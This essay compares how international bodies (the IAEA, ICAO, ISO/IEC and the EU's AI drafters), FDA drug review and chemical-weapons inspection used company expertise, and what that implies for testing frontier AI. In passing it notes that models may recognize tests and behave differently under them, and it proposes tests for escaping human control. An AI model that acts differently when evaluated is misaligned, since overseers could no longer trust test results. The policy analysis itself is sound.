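On December 3 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed such reports and said it was not slowing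 AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they argued that testing gives defenders time.

They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser supports closer work with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous discoveries. But she thinks slowing the research itself would be a mistake, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She cofounded a company that sells encryption products, and the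 AI companies prefer not to stop, but neither fact makes the argument wrong.

The best reply is that even a short delay could be valuable while the world is replacing its encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for judging the danger. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

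X + Y > Z

An enemy can record a message today and read it later. If a medical record must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs four years to change its systems, an attack that arrives within fourteen years will expose some records. A pause helps if it delays the attack, which it does only if nobody else makes the discovery in the meantime. Research can help by shortening the time needed to change systems. After their findings, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the planned replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

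I find Goldwasser's argument more convincing for cryptography than I would for nuclear weapons. People can replace an encryption method once they know it is weak, but no comparable fix protects a city after someone publishes a better way to build a bomb. A committee would therefore need different disclosure rules for the two subjects.

### How long the state's lead might last

The cryptography discoveries are a serious counterexample to the idea that hazard knowledge belongs to governments, but they don't prove that the companies knew something the NSA did not. The agency may have found the same weaknesses years ago and kept them for its own use, much as GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret until 1997. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this, though a British official might not know everything the NSA knows. The NSA's alarm fits either explanation, because the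 agency would have worried about others learning its secret as well as about being surprised.

Governments may also still be needed to judge claimed attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that some attacks are easy to check. Anthropic's attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. A slight theoretical speedup is harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts may have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

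A company that can break a cipher can prove it to an international committee by reading messages that the members encrypted themselves, without revealing its method. This is an unusual advantage of cryptography, because nobody can safely demonstrate a weapon that way. But the companies could not have used this test to prove a weakness they had not yet turned into a working attack.

In cyberattack more generally, the state has begun to depend on company tools. In April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that two months later some NSA analysts lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the administration restricted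 its export. By August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was saying "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The NSA's staff intercept foreign communications and can learn which networks a hostile government is trying to enter. A company usually sees only attacks that involve its own products or customers, and a better model would not remove the NSA's advantage. VandeHei goes too far, though, in considering the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities, given what the American testing institute has published.

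The lead in nuclear weapons looks more durable. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, which no AI company can repeat. Designers also rely on tacit knowledge that may never have entered a model's training data. Secrecy about the basic design is a weaker barrier. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that the laboratory thought credible. A capable model might shorten such work. That is one reason to want a weapons specialist on the committee, but it also means the specialist's knowledge may not remain exclusive.

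## Committee rules and memberships compared: the IAEA, ICAO and AI standards bodies

Committee membership rules partly determine whether a weapons specialist or a company engineer can help write an international rule. At the IAEA and ICAO, governments nominate the members of the main committees, and companies take part mostly through trade associations. Company employees hold a much larger share of the seats on the committees that write AI standards.

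### The IAEA's committees

The IAEA's five safety standards committees deal with nuclear safety, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies. States nominate representatives and alternates, and an IAEA deputy director general appoints them. Under the IAEA's terms of reference, members should consult interested parties at home and present a national view. They normally meet twice a year for up to five working days, usually at their government's expense. A state that does not want to send anyone can name a corresponding member, who receives the papers and sends written comments.

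The terms of reference contain no voting procedure. The committees try to reach consensus, so a member who keeps objecting can probably hold up a draft, though no rule gives anyone a veto.

The IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards sits above the five committees. The director general appoints its members for four years and tries to balance the world's regions. Each member may bring one technical adviser. The commission decides whether to endorse what the committees have approved. The most important standards then go to the Board of Governors, while the more detailed safety guides need only the director general's authority.

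According to the Spanish regulator, CSN (2025), the commission had 25 members in December 2025, all from nuclear regulators and each from a different country. They all came from regulators because states may nominate only regulatory officials. This rule works only because so many countries have a nuclear regulator with experienced senior staff. If an AI organization copied it today, many governments would have to send someone from a data protection or telecommunications authority.

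The subject committees are larger. IAEA's *TRANSSC Membership* (2025) lists transport committee members from 62 countries, nine of which have only corresponding members. It doesn't give the members' employers. Thirteen organizations attend as observers. Six are public international bodies such as ICAO and the European Commission, and five represent industries, including airlines and nuclear companies. The other two are ISO and the international federation of airline pilots' associations. No company has a seat under its own name.

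Observers attend by invitation. They can comment on a draft, but IAEA staff must give precedence to a state's comment if it conflicts with an observer's, according to the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020).

A company can get around this by persuading its own government. According to GRS's *Development of IAEA safety standards*, Germany's environment ministry announces each draft in the official gazette and invites proposals from anyone interested. GRS, a technical organization that supports the ministry, gathers comments from industry, expert organizations and the public. A German manufacturer's objection could therefore reach the IAEA as part of Germany's comments, which outrank those of any trade association.

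Company specialists may also help earlier, because the IAEA invites outside experts to the meetings that prepare first drafts. Governments control the committee seats, but members may bring experts with them to fill gaps in their governments' knowledge.

Some of the comments are very detailed. In a table that the IAEA (2025) compiled, Pakistan's representative asked to replace "components" with "items" in a paragraph on commercial-grade parts, which are ordinary industrial products used in nuclear plants. The representative cited an American regulatory guide, an engineering standard and guidelines from EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. Officials from a country that did not invent reactors can comment in this much detail because others have written so much down. Frontier AI has far fewer public documents of this kind.

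### ICAO's commission and panels

ICAO's Air Navigation Commission grew from 19 to 21 members in June 2026, after Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify an amendment to the Chicago Convention enlarging it, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). ICAO's council then had to consider whom to appoint to the two new seats.

The convention requires members to have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics". According to ICAO, the council appoints the members, who do not represent any state's interests and must use their expertise independently. The convention does not restrict who members work for, so a government could nominate an airline pilot or a retired aircraft designer.

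A member of an IAEA committee should present a national view, whereas an ICAO commissioner should give a professional opinion even if it is inconvenient at home. It is hard to know how often commissioners do so. The government that nominated them generally pays their salary while they serve, and it can nominate someone else next time.

The commission leaves most of the detailed work to more than a dozen panels on subjects such as airworthiness and dangerous goods. States and international organizations nominate the panel members, who should also give their own professional opinions. The airlines' association, IATA, and the manufacturers' association, ICCAIA, can therefore place specialists on the panels that develop standards. Air traffic controllers follow the commission's work through a liaison officer from their international federation, IFATCA. *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO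 Air Navigation Commission* (2026), written for the federation's 2026 conference, covers three of the commission's sessions.

Companies lose most of their formal influence after the panel stage. The commission reviews the draft and sends it to states and international organizations for comment. It then reviews the draft again and recommends it to the council, where only states vote and adoption takes a two-thirds majority. Even then, the standard does not take effect if most member states disapprove, and a state that cannot comply can notify ICAO of the difference.

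ICAO thus uses manufacturers' design knowledge openly, even though aviation has had public laboratories for more than a century. An AI organization could do the same by putting company engineers on its panels and keeping them off the commission. But the commissioners would need enough interactional expertise to notice when a panel had written a rule that suited its members' employers.

### ISO and IEC's AI committee

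ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Each participating national standards organization has one vote and sends experts to the working groups that draft the standards. An American organization runs the subcommittee's secretariat, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei when the group started in 2018. In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers. Roberts and Ziosi later counted 45 members and 25 observers in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*

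The people who propose and draft SC 42's standards cannot be counted by employer, because very little public information about them exists. This was one reason that, for a 2025 study, Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in large language models. The experts included people who write standards at ISO and similar bodies, people who work for rival organizations, and people in companies and governments who use the standards.

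Several interviewees said that certain large technology companies had a great deal of influence. One said these companies pay people very well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

Some interviewees also described companies placing employees on the national committees of several countries at once. This could matter because ISO approves a draft international standard only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 45 countries vote, 12 votes against will block a draft. Interviewees said that members from poorer countries often abstain, and abstentions do not count. If 15 of the 45 abstain, 8 votes against are enough. A company with employees on eight national committees might then be able to block a draft if they persuaded each committee to vote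 against it.

Yet some of the companies that know the most about frontier models hardly take part. The interviewees described OpenAI, among others, as largely absent. Internet companies had to agree on standards for their equipment to work together, but a chatbot does not need to work with a competitor's, so OpenAI had little reason to learn ISO's complicated procedures. One interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with those procedures, and ISO standards usually take 18 to 36 months to develop. Developers have put more effort into faster groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

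SC 42 may therefore have the disadvantages of company influence without the companies' best knowledge. A standards specialist at a large technology company knows how to steer a document through a committee but may never have helped train a frontier model.

These findings call for some caution because the quoted interviewees are anonymous and the paper does not give the number who complained about large companies. Fairness is also an unusually contested subject. For example, under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most favored group's. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. More technical knowledge would not settle such a disagreement, but it could help a lot in deciding how to test a model for hacking ability.

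Making a committee more open can also cause problems. Some interviewees complained about newcomers who could not attend regularly and reopened nearly settled questions. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should write general standards for well-understood problems and leave detailed, fast-changing specifications to other groups. For instance, ISO might require a developer to test its model, while a consortium supplied and updated the test questions. They consider government AI testing institutes well suited to the detailed work but found that the institutes had weak links to the standards bodies.

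### Europe's two groups of drafters

The European Union uses standards to fill in the details of its AI Act. A company that follows the relevant European standards is legally presumed to have complied. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The committee works mainly on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the training of frontier models.

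National standards organizations send experts to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 of these experts and found that about 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent for civil society groups. Many of the companies use AI or advise others about it, so the share working for AI developers is smaller than 55 percent. After the committee fell behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let a small group finish the most delayed drafts and to allow some standards to skip a final vote, which left fewer people to settle the wording.

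The EU took a different approach to general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. The European Commission chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Nine worked or studied at universities, three worked at nonprofit institutes and one worked independently. None worked for a company the code would cover. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, led the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Marta Ziosi, who carried out the ISO interviews with Roberts, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, so she had also worked on a faster alternative to ISO.

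Almost a thousand people took part in the wider process, and the model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts published three drafts before releasing the final code in July 2025, a little over nine months after the first meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

People who don't work for AI companies can evidently write serious rules for frontier AI, and quickly. But the experts who wrote the code partly relied on the companies. Each developer must assess severe risks before releasing a model, and must decide for itself, in advance, what level of risk is unacceptable for its models. The experts may have thought this the best policy while the science was changing, but it also let them write a rule without knowing what the companies knew.

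### Bringing in the government institutes

In 2024 Kristina Fort of Pivotal Research proposed giving government testing institutes a bigger part in international AI standards work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* sets out three ways to do this and judges each on speed, expertise and legitimacy, by which she means whether enough countries and interested groups would accept the results.

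Under the first option, institutes from eleven friendly members, including the EU, would write standards among themselves. Fort rates this high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. The second option would add China, or might involve only the United States and China. She expects medium speed, medium legitimacy and high expertise from it. Under the third, the institutes would work through SC 42 by advising their national standards organizations or getting their own staff nominated to the working groups. She rates this high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

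Fort's ratings are judgments, since nobody had tried the first two arrangements. But she is right that most of SC 42's members are general standards organizations, which collect views from people in their own countries and have little deep knowledge of AI themselves, so companies can easily supply the technical arguments. An institute could give a national delegation someone who has tested models and does not work for the companies that make them. Fort acknowledges that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff.

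A group resembling her first model already exists. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched an international network of government institutes. All the founding members are public bodies, but their capacity varies widely, and some had barely begun to hire. The network has run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same model and compare their methods. It changed its name in December 2025 and now describes its subject as the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI.

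The network does not issue standards, but it could give a standards committee several governments' results from the same test, which no company can offer. Members would have to be free to share their results, and the American center's orders in 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations are an obstacle.

### A testing rule in fourteen steps

Suppose a new international AI organization used the IAEA's drafting procedure to write a rule requiring developers to test, before release, whether a frontier model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, escape human control or help a novice make a biological weapon.

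The IAEA's procedure has fourteen steps:

1. A member of the agency's staff writes a proposal.
2. Other staff review it.
3. The subject committees review it.
4. The Commission on Safety Standards reviews it.
5. Staff and invited experts write a draft.
6. Other staff review the draft.
7. The committees decide whether to send it to governments.
8. Member states have 120 days to comment.
9. Staff revise the draft.
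10. Other staff review it again.
11. The committees check how staff have dealt with the comments.
12. The agency edits the text and the commission endorses it.
13. The Board of Governors approves it, if it is one of the most important standards.
14. The agency publishes it.

The IAEA's minimum times for the first eleven steps add up to between 23 and 35 months, depending mainly on how long the drafting takes. The agency is trying to speed this up. In December 2025 the commission supported replacing two review stages with one and cutting the comment period to 60 days, according to Russian regulator Rostechnadzor (2025). Those changes might save four to six months.

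**Proposal (steps 1 to 4).** A government nominee could write much of the case for the rule, since public bodies know a lot about the hazards and have published test results. The nominee might have trouble showing that the subject is ready for a standard. Under the IAEA's long-term plan (2025), a safety guide on a new topic needs a mature body of knowledge, and without one the alternative is a less formal report. Tests of hacking ability might meet this requirement, but tests of whether a model would escape human control are newer and might have to start as a report.

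The proposal must also define a frontier model. A nominee could set a threshold based on the computation used in training. They could use outside estimates to check whether a model was far above the threshold, but for a model near it they could only ask the company, since leading developers often keep the exact figures secret.

**Drafting (step 5).** The draft needs five main parts, and a nominee's position is different for each:

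| Part of the rule | What a government nominee could do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to test for | Write it | Weapons and security agencies know the hazards |
| Which kinds of test to use | Write it | Government institutes have designed and run such tests |
| How hard to try to bring out a model's abilities | Write a first version, then check it | Institutes can try different computing budgets, but a new model may need methods only its maker knows |
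| When during training to test | Ask a company | Only developers see the unfinished versions of a model |
| Which later changes require a new test | Mostly ask, then check some answers | A developer knows what it changed, and an institute can compare the model before and after |

The timing of tests matters because a developer might start using a model inside the company weeks before releasing it. A nominee could require tests at regular intervals during training without asking anyone, but would not know whether the interval was sensible or whether one test would take an hour's work or cause a week's delay.

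The IAEA's recent work shows how much a technical secretariat can prepare in advance. In January 2026 its staff proposed revising the agency's requirements for reactor design, which fit water-cooled reactors best, to cover newer types cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. By then they had published a report on how far the existing standards suited such reactors, and had consulted experts from regulators and from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on reactor research. IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026) sorts the requirements into those that apply to every reactor, those that need small changes in wording, and those that suit only water-cooled reactors on land and need equivalents for other types.

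An AI committee could borrow this method. A duty to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might apply to all frontier models, while instructions for testing models that work for days without supervision would go in a separate section. However, few public bodies could tell the committee how the next generation of models will work, whereas the IAEA could ask public bodies about new reactors.

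**First review and comments (steps 6 to 8).** Staff check the draft against the organization's other publications, and then the committees review it. A nominee from a country with a testing institute could ask colleagues to try the draft rule on an open-weight model. They might find that two laboratories following the same instructions got different scores, and send the draft back. This would be a proper check that needed no company's permission. A nominee from a country without an institute could check whether the text was clear and fitted national law, but would have to trust others about the tests.

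Every government would then have 120 days to comment. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments would receive most of the companies' objections. Other governments might see an objection only after one of those two had adopted it, and they might not see the evidence behind it.

**Revision and second review (steps 9 to 11).** If a trade association commented that a required test would take three months, and Brazil commented that the test was essential, the IAEA's rule would give Brazil's comment precedence. The rule protects the committee from industry pressure but does not settle whether the test would take three months. An institute could check that by running the test. If the delay came from the company's own training process, a nominee could only ask for the schedule and judge whether it was plausible.

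At the second review, members should comment only on how staff have handled earlier comments. That keeps the process moving, but it assumes the technology has stayed much the same. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone kept doubling every eight months, as Britain's testing institute estimated in 2025, it would grow over the shortest 23-month process by a factor of

2^(23/8) ≈ 7.3

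so a task at the limit of models' ability when staff wrote the proposal might be easy by step 11. A nominee could avoid this problem by writing a method for choosing tasks into the rule and leaving the tasks themselves in a document that institutes update every few months.

During approval (steps 12 to 14), the commission should receive no new technical comments. Its members would check that the rule was consistent with other rules and that regulators could use it, and the governing board would decide whether it was politically acceptable. Government officials can do this work without having built an AI model. They would still be approving provisions on training that came largely from companies, unless someone had tested those provisions earlier.

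### What membership lists leave out

The members of the committee that approves a standard may not have written it. At the IAEA, a staff member is responsible for the draft and invites outside experts to help, and these experts need not belong to the approving committee. The agency credits contributors afterward, and the draft of a new IAEA standard on operating nuclear plants ends with a list of the people who helped draft and review it. That list would be a better guide to who supplied the knowledge than the committee's membership, but it does not show how much each person contributed.

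Membership lists also do not always show which companies can influence a committee. A delegate who represents a small country at ISO may work for a multinational company with an office there. At the IAEA, a listed representative may have brought a manufacturer's engineer as an adviser. A developer with nobody on SC 42 may still influence its standards if the drafters copy a testing method that the developer published.

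The lists also don't show where people worked before. Someone who moved from a nuclear utility to a regulator last year counts as a regulator, as does someone who has worked there for thirty years. The positions held by the independent experts who led the EU code don't show their earlier jobs either. Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, ran a research foundation in Alicante at the time but had worked for Microsoft, Telefónica and Vodafone. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair who was studying at Cambridge, had helped set up Britain's testing institute while advising the government.

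Such careers can bring useful knowledge, lasting loyalties or both. A committee could publish each member's employers over the past ten years, any shares they hold, and which parts of a standard they drafted. That would help outsiders judge a member's independence, but they would still need to hear the member question a company's engineers to judge their understanding.

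## Comparison with medicines and chemical weapons control, where companies also held the knowledge

The regulation of medicines suggests that the origin of expertise does not decide what governments can bring to a committee. A drug company applying to sell a new medicine usually knows more about it than anyone else, yet regulators regularly turn companies down. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) recommend that people who look to nuclear weapons for lessons about AI also look at heavily regulated industries such as pharmaceuticals, aviation and finance.

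Expertise in medicines is only partly privately born. Public money pays for much of the biology behind new drugs, and wartime governments organized the mass production of penicillin. But companies do most of the work of turning a promising molecule into a product, and they keep much of what they learn secret.

### How the FDA built its reviewers

In 1937 an American company, Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting poison and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, sales could begin.

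The FDA had few people to read this evidence. When Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined in 1960, it had seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing drugs. One of her first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

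Neither Kelsey nor thalidomide's makers knew how the drug worked, but she could tell weak evidence from strong. As a graduate student at the University of Chicago, she had helped show what made the 1937 elixir deadly. She judged a product she could not have developed herself, which is what Collins and Evans mean by interactional expertise.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide's approval, had a weak legal position. The company applying to sell the drug had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and the FDA had no proper record of who had taken them. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on trials, made companies prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA didn't object.

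The FDA then had to apply the new standard to thousands of medicines it had allowed onto the market since 1938. It had too few reviewers, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene panels of outside specialists. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. At the start of 2025 it had roughly 19,000 employees, more than 5,000 of them in its drug center. That spring the government announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs but said they would spare reviewers.

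### What the right to trial data added

An American company must now send the FDA its plans before giving a new drug to people. It then waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. When the company applies to sell the drug, it hands over results for individual patients along with its own summary. FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis, leave out a hospital with doubtful records, or examine the patients who dropped out. Inspectors visit hospitals and compare the company's data with the original charts.

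Over the years this has given the agency a record of many competing companies' failures as well as their successes, and no single company has such a record.

The main method of testing drugs, the randomized trial, also suits an outside reviewer, who does not need to know why a drug works. Chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or an older treatment, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. The companies that knew how to make the drugs never had a monopoly on how to test them. Much of the method came from public research, including a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948.

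Trials can still miss rare harms. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/n. For a trial with 3,000 patients this is

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

or one patient in 1,000, which could mean 1,000 injuries among a million users. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order companies to carry out further safety studies after a drug goes on sale.

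The FDA runs very few trials and relies on its right to see the results of everyone else's. Britain's AI Security Institute runs many tests itself but has no legal right to the results of a developer's own tests.

### Company fees and the capture criticism

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. In recent years company fees have paid for nearly half of the agency's budget and about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The first five years of fees paid for about 600 extra staff. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

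Critics worry that the fees lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies help negotiate the FDA's review deadlines every five years, and a reviewer short of time may not pursue a doubt. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. Critics also worry about reviewers who leave to work for industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two physicians, found in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer and blood specialists who had left the FDA's review staff went on to work for or advise drug companies.

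Defenders reply that a company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and that patients also die because of slow reviews. They add that without the fees the agency would have fewer people able to challenge a company. Their case is persuasive about single decisions but less so about the deadlines, which the industry helps to set for every drug at once.

More expertise would not always help. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although the agency's own statistical reviewer had found the evidence inadequate and none of its outside advisers had voted that the main trial provided enough evidence. Congressional investigators later criticized how closely FDA officials had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen.

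Governments could charge AI developers similar fees, which would ease the shortage of money at testing institutes. But hundreds of companies pay the FDA, while a frontier AI regulator might get most of its fees from five or six, so each would have more influence over the regulator.

### Writing guidelines with drug companies

Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to spare companies from repeating much the same tests for each market. Regulators from other countries, including Brazil and China, have since joined.

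Experts from the companies and the regulators first agree on a technical document. The regulators turn it into a draft guideline, ask for public comments and revise it. They then adopt the final text, and each applies it under its own law. Companies help with the drafting but have no say in the final decision, much as at ICAO.

In one early dispute, American regulators wanted companies to test drugs on dogs and other non-rodents for twelve months, while European regulators accepted six. The regulators examined cases from their own files in which a longer study had revealed something new, and in 1998 the ICH settled on nine months for most drugs. John Abraham, a sociologist who has studied the ICH, argues that harmonization has tended to favor cheaper testing over safety. But the regulators could debate the right length because they had years of data from many companies. Government AI testers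 have no such files on training runs, so they would find it hard to settle a similar dispute about how often developers should test a model during training.

### How industry helped to write the chemical weapons treaty

Knowledge of nerve agents began partly in companies but soon became largely military. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides in 1936 when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. German law required companies to report inventions of military value, and the army took over the work. In the 1950s, insecticide research at the British company ICI helped government scientists develop the group of agents that includes VX. The American and Soviet governments later made tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons.

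When diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, they could ask their own defense laboratories about nerve agents. But they knew much less about ordinary chemical plants. For example, a factory can easily turn thiodiglycol into mustard gas, but manufacturers also used it in ballpoint pen ink. To write sensible rules, the negotiators had to know how much of it companies made, who bought it and how easily a plant could switch from one product to another.

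Industry associations supplied much of this information. In 1989, officials and company representatives from more than sixty countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. The companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also feared that inspectors would leak trade secrets, so they had good reason to help design the inspections.

Governments then tested the inspections in dozens of trials at working chemical plants from 1988, including one in West Virginia. A team might compare the raw materials a plant had bought with the products it had sold, check whether the equipment suited the declared process, and take samples. Company staff could tell inspectors which records would help with these checks and which would only reveal how a product was made.

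British officials also held practice inspections at military sites, where they worked out how to let inspectors in without showing them everything. Under the final treaty, a site's owner may cover sensitive equipment during some inspections but must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns another way. A separate annex protects confidential information.

American companies had a commercial reason to support the treaty too, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Their association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

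The treaty's organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), opened in The Hague in 1997. Before the pandemic, it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 eligible ones. For outside analysis, it uses national laboratories that have shown in regular tests that they can identify unknown chemicals. AI testing institutes could check one another similarly, by seeing which of them find a weakness planted in a model.

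The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members. Governments nominate them, the director-general appoints them, and they give advice as individuals. Most have come from universities, defense laboratories and other public institutes, and few from chemical companies. Even with members from defense laboratories, the board reported in 2013 that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, existed. Some governments knew a good deal about them but had kept quiet. After an attack with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the treaty's members agreed to add such agents to its list of the most dangerous chemicals, the first change to the treaty's lists since it took effect.

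### What let governments catch up

Four conditions helped governments in both fields, and frontier AI has them only in part:

| Condition | Medicines | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Companies must submit trial data before they can sell a drug | Treaty members must open declared plants to inspectors | The EU can demand information and model access, but Britain and the United States rely mainly on cooperation |
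| Time | A new drug often takes ten years to reach patients | Trial inspections began years before the treaty, and the main agents were decades old | Developers often replace a model within months |
| Stable methods | Randomized trials have worked in much the same way since the 1940s | Laboratories can identify a chemical reliably | Tests become too easy, and a model may recognize them |
| Careers | Reviewers can spend a whole career at the FDA | Defense laboratories offer long careers, though most OPCW staff must leave after seven years | The institutes are young, and many contracts are short |

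A legislature could grant legal access fairly quickly, and it could pay for better careers. Time seems harder to provide, but the FDA gets some of its time from the law, which bars a company from selling a drug until the agency has finished its review. A similar rule for AI would give testers longer than the few weeks they often have now. It would also delay useful models, and a developer in another country might not wait.

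Legislation cannot provide stable methods for testing AI. A drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial, but an AI model may, so testers with full access and plenty of time may still not know whether a good result means the model is safe.

### What earlier comparisons make of private development

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many treat private industry's leading role in AI as an important difference, because states controlled nuclear technology early on. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses are reasonable, but none shows that a government can do for AI what it did for reactors.

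*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The encryption example suggests that the origin of expertise does not by itself decide whether governments can control a technology. Governments had almost all the expertise in encryption before the 1970s, and the United States later restricted exports of strong encryption. The restrictions probably slowed its spread, but determined users could still get it. They also cost American companies sales and left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer attributes the failure largely to a breakdown of agreement between the government and the private sector.

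*Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), an earlier doctoral thesis by Jade Leung of the AI Security Institute, examines how states, companies and researchers behaved as aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography developed in the United States. Aerospace and cryptography began as "defense-first" technologies and biotechnology as a "civilian-first" one. These origins affected which goal the government put first, which was security in aerospace and cryptography and economic growth in biotechnology.

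Leung suggests that a technology's origin might have other effects, such as making a government less willing to restrict companies in a civilian field, but concludes that three cases are too few to test this. Leung classes AI as civilian-first and finds that the US government never built comparable in-house capacity to develop it, but still predicted that the government would gain control over AI companies, especially through export controls. Later US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips fit this prediction, though they show that a government can control a technology's inputs without knowing how to build it.

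A government may also be able to make up for missing expertise through its influence as a customer, as in aerospace. Aerospace companies needed government contracts to survive, so the government could count on using their engineers even as its own capacity declined. AI developers have a huge commercial market, so governments have less of this influence over them.

### Partnerships between governments and companies

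All these comparisons find that governments end up working closely with companies, but they mean different things by partnership.

In Leung's account, a government comes to depend on companies as they take over the research, so it starts renting commercial satellites or paying biotechnology firms to prepare for biological attacks. It may become a skilled buyer, but it does not learn to judge safety just by buying.

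Vermeer describes the internet as perhaps the best example of a partnership led by the private sector. The US government paid for the early research, became a major customer and left most of the technical decisions to others, giving up some control as a result. The body that writes internet standards once refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier. Vermeer thinks this model might suit AI that poses little danger.

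Vermeer prefers genetic engineering as the example for AI that is accessible but dangerous. In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists, lawyers and government officials, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on how to resume experiments that researchers had voluntarily stopped. Most of the expertise came from the researchers, and respected public bodies helped them turn it into rules. The researchers were few and broadly agreed about the risks, whereas AI developers compete with each other and disagree about them.

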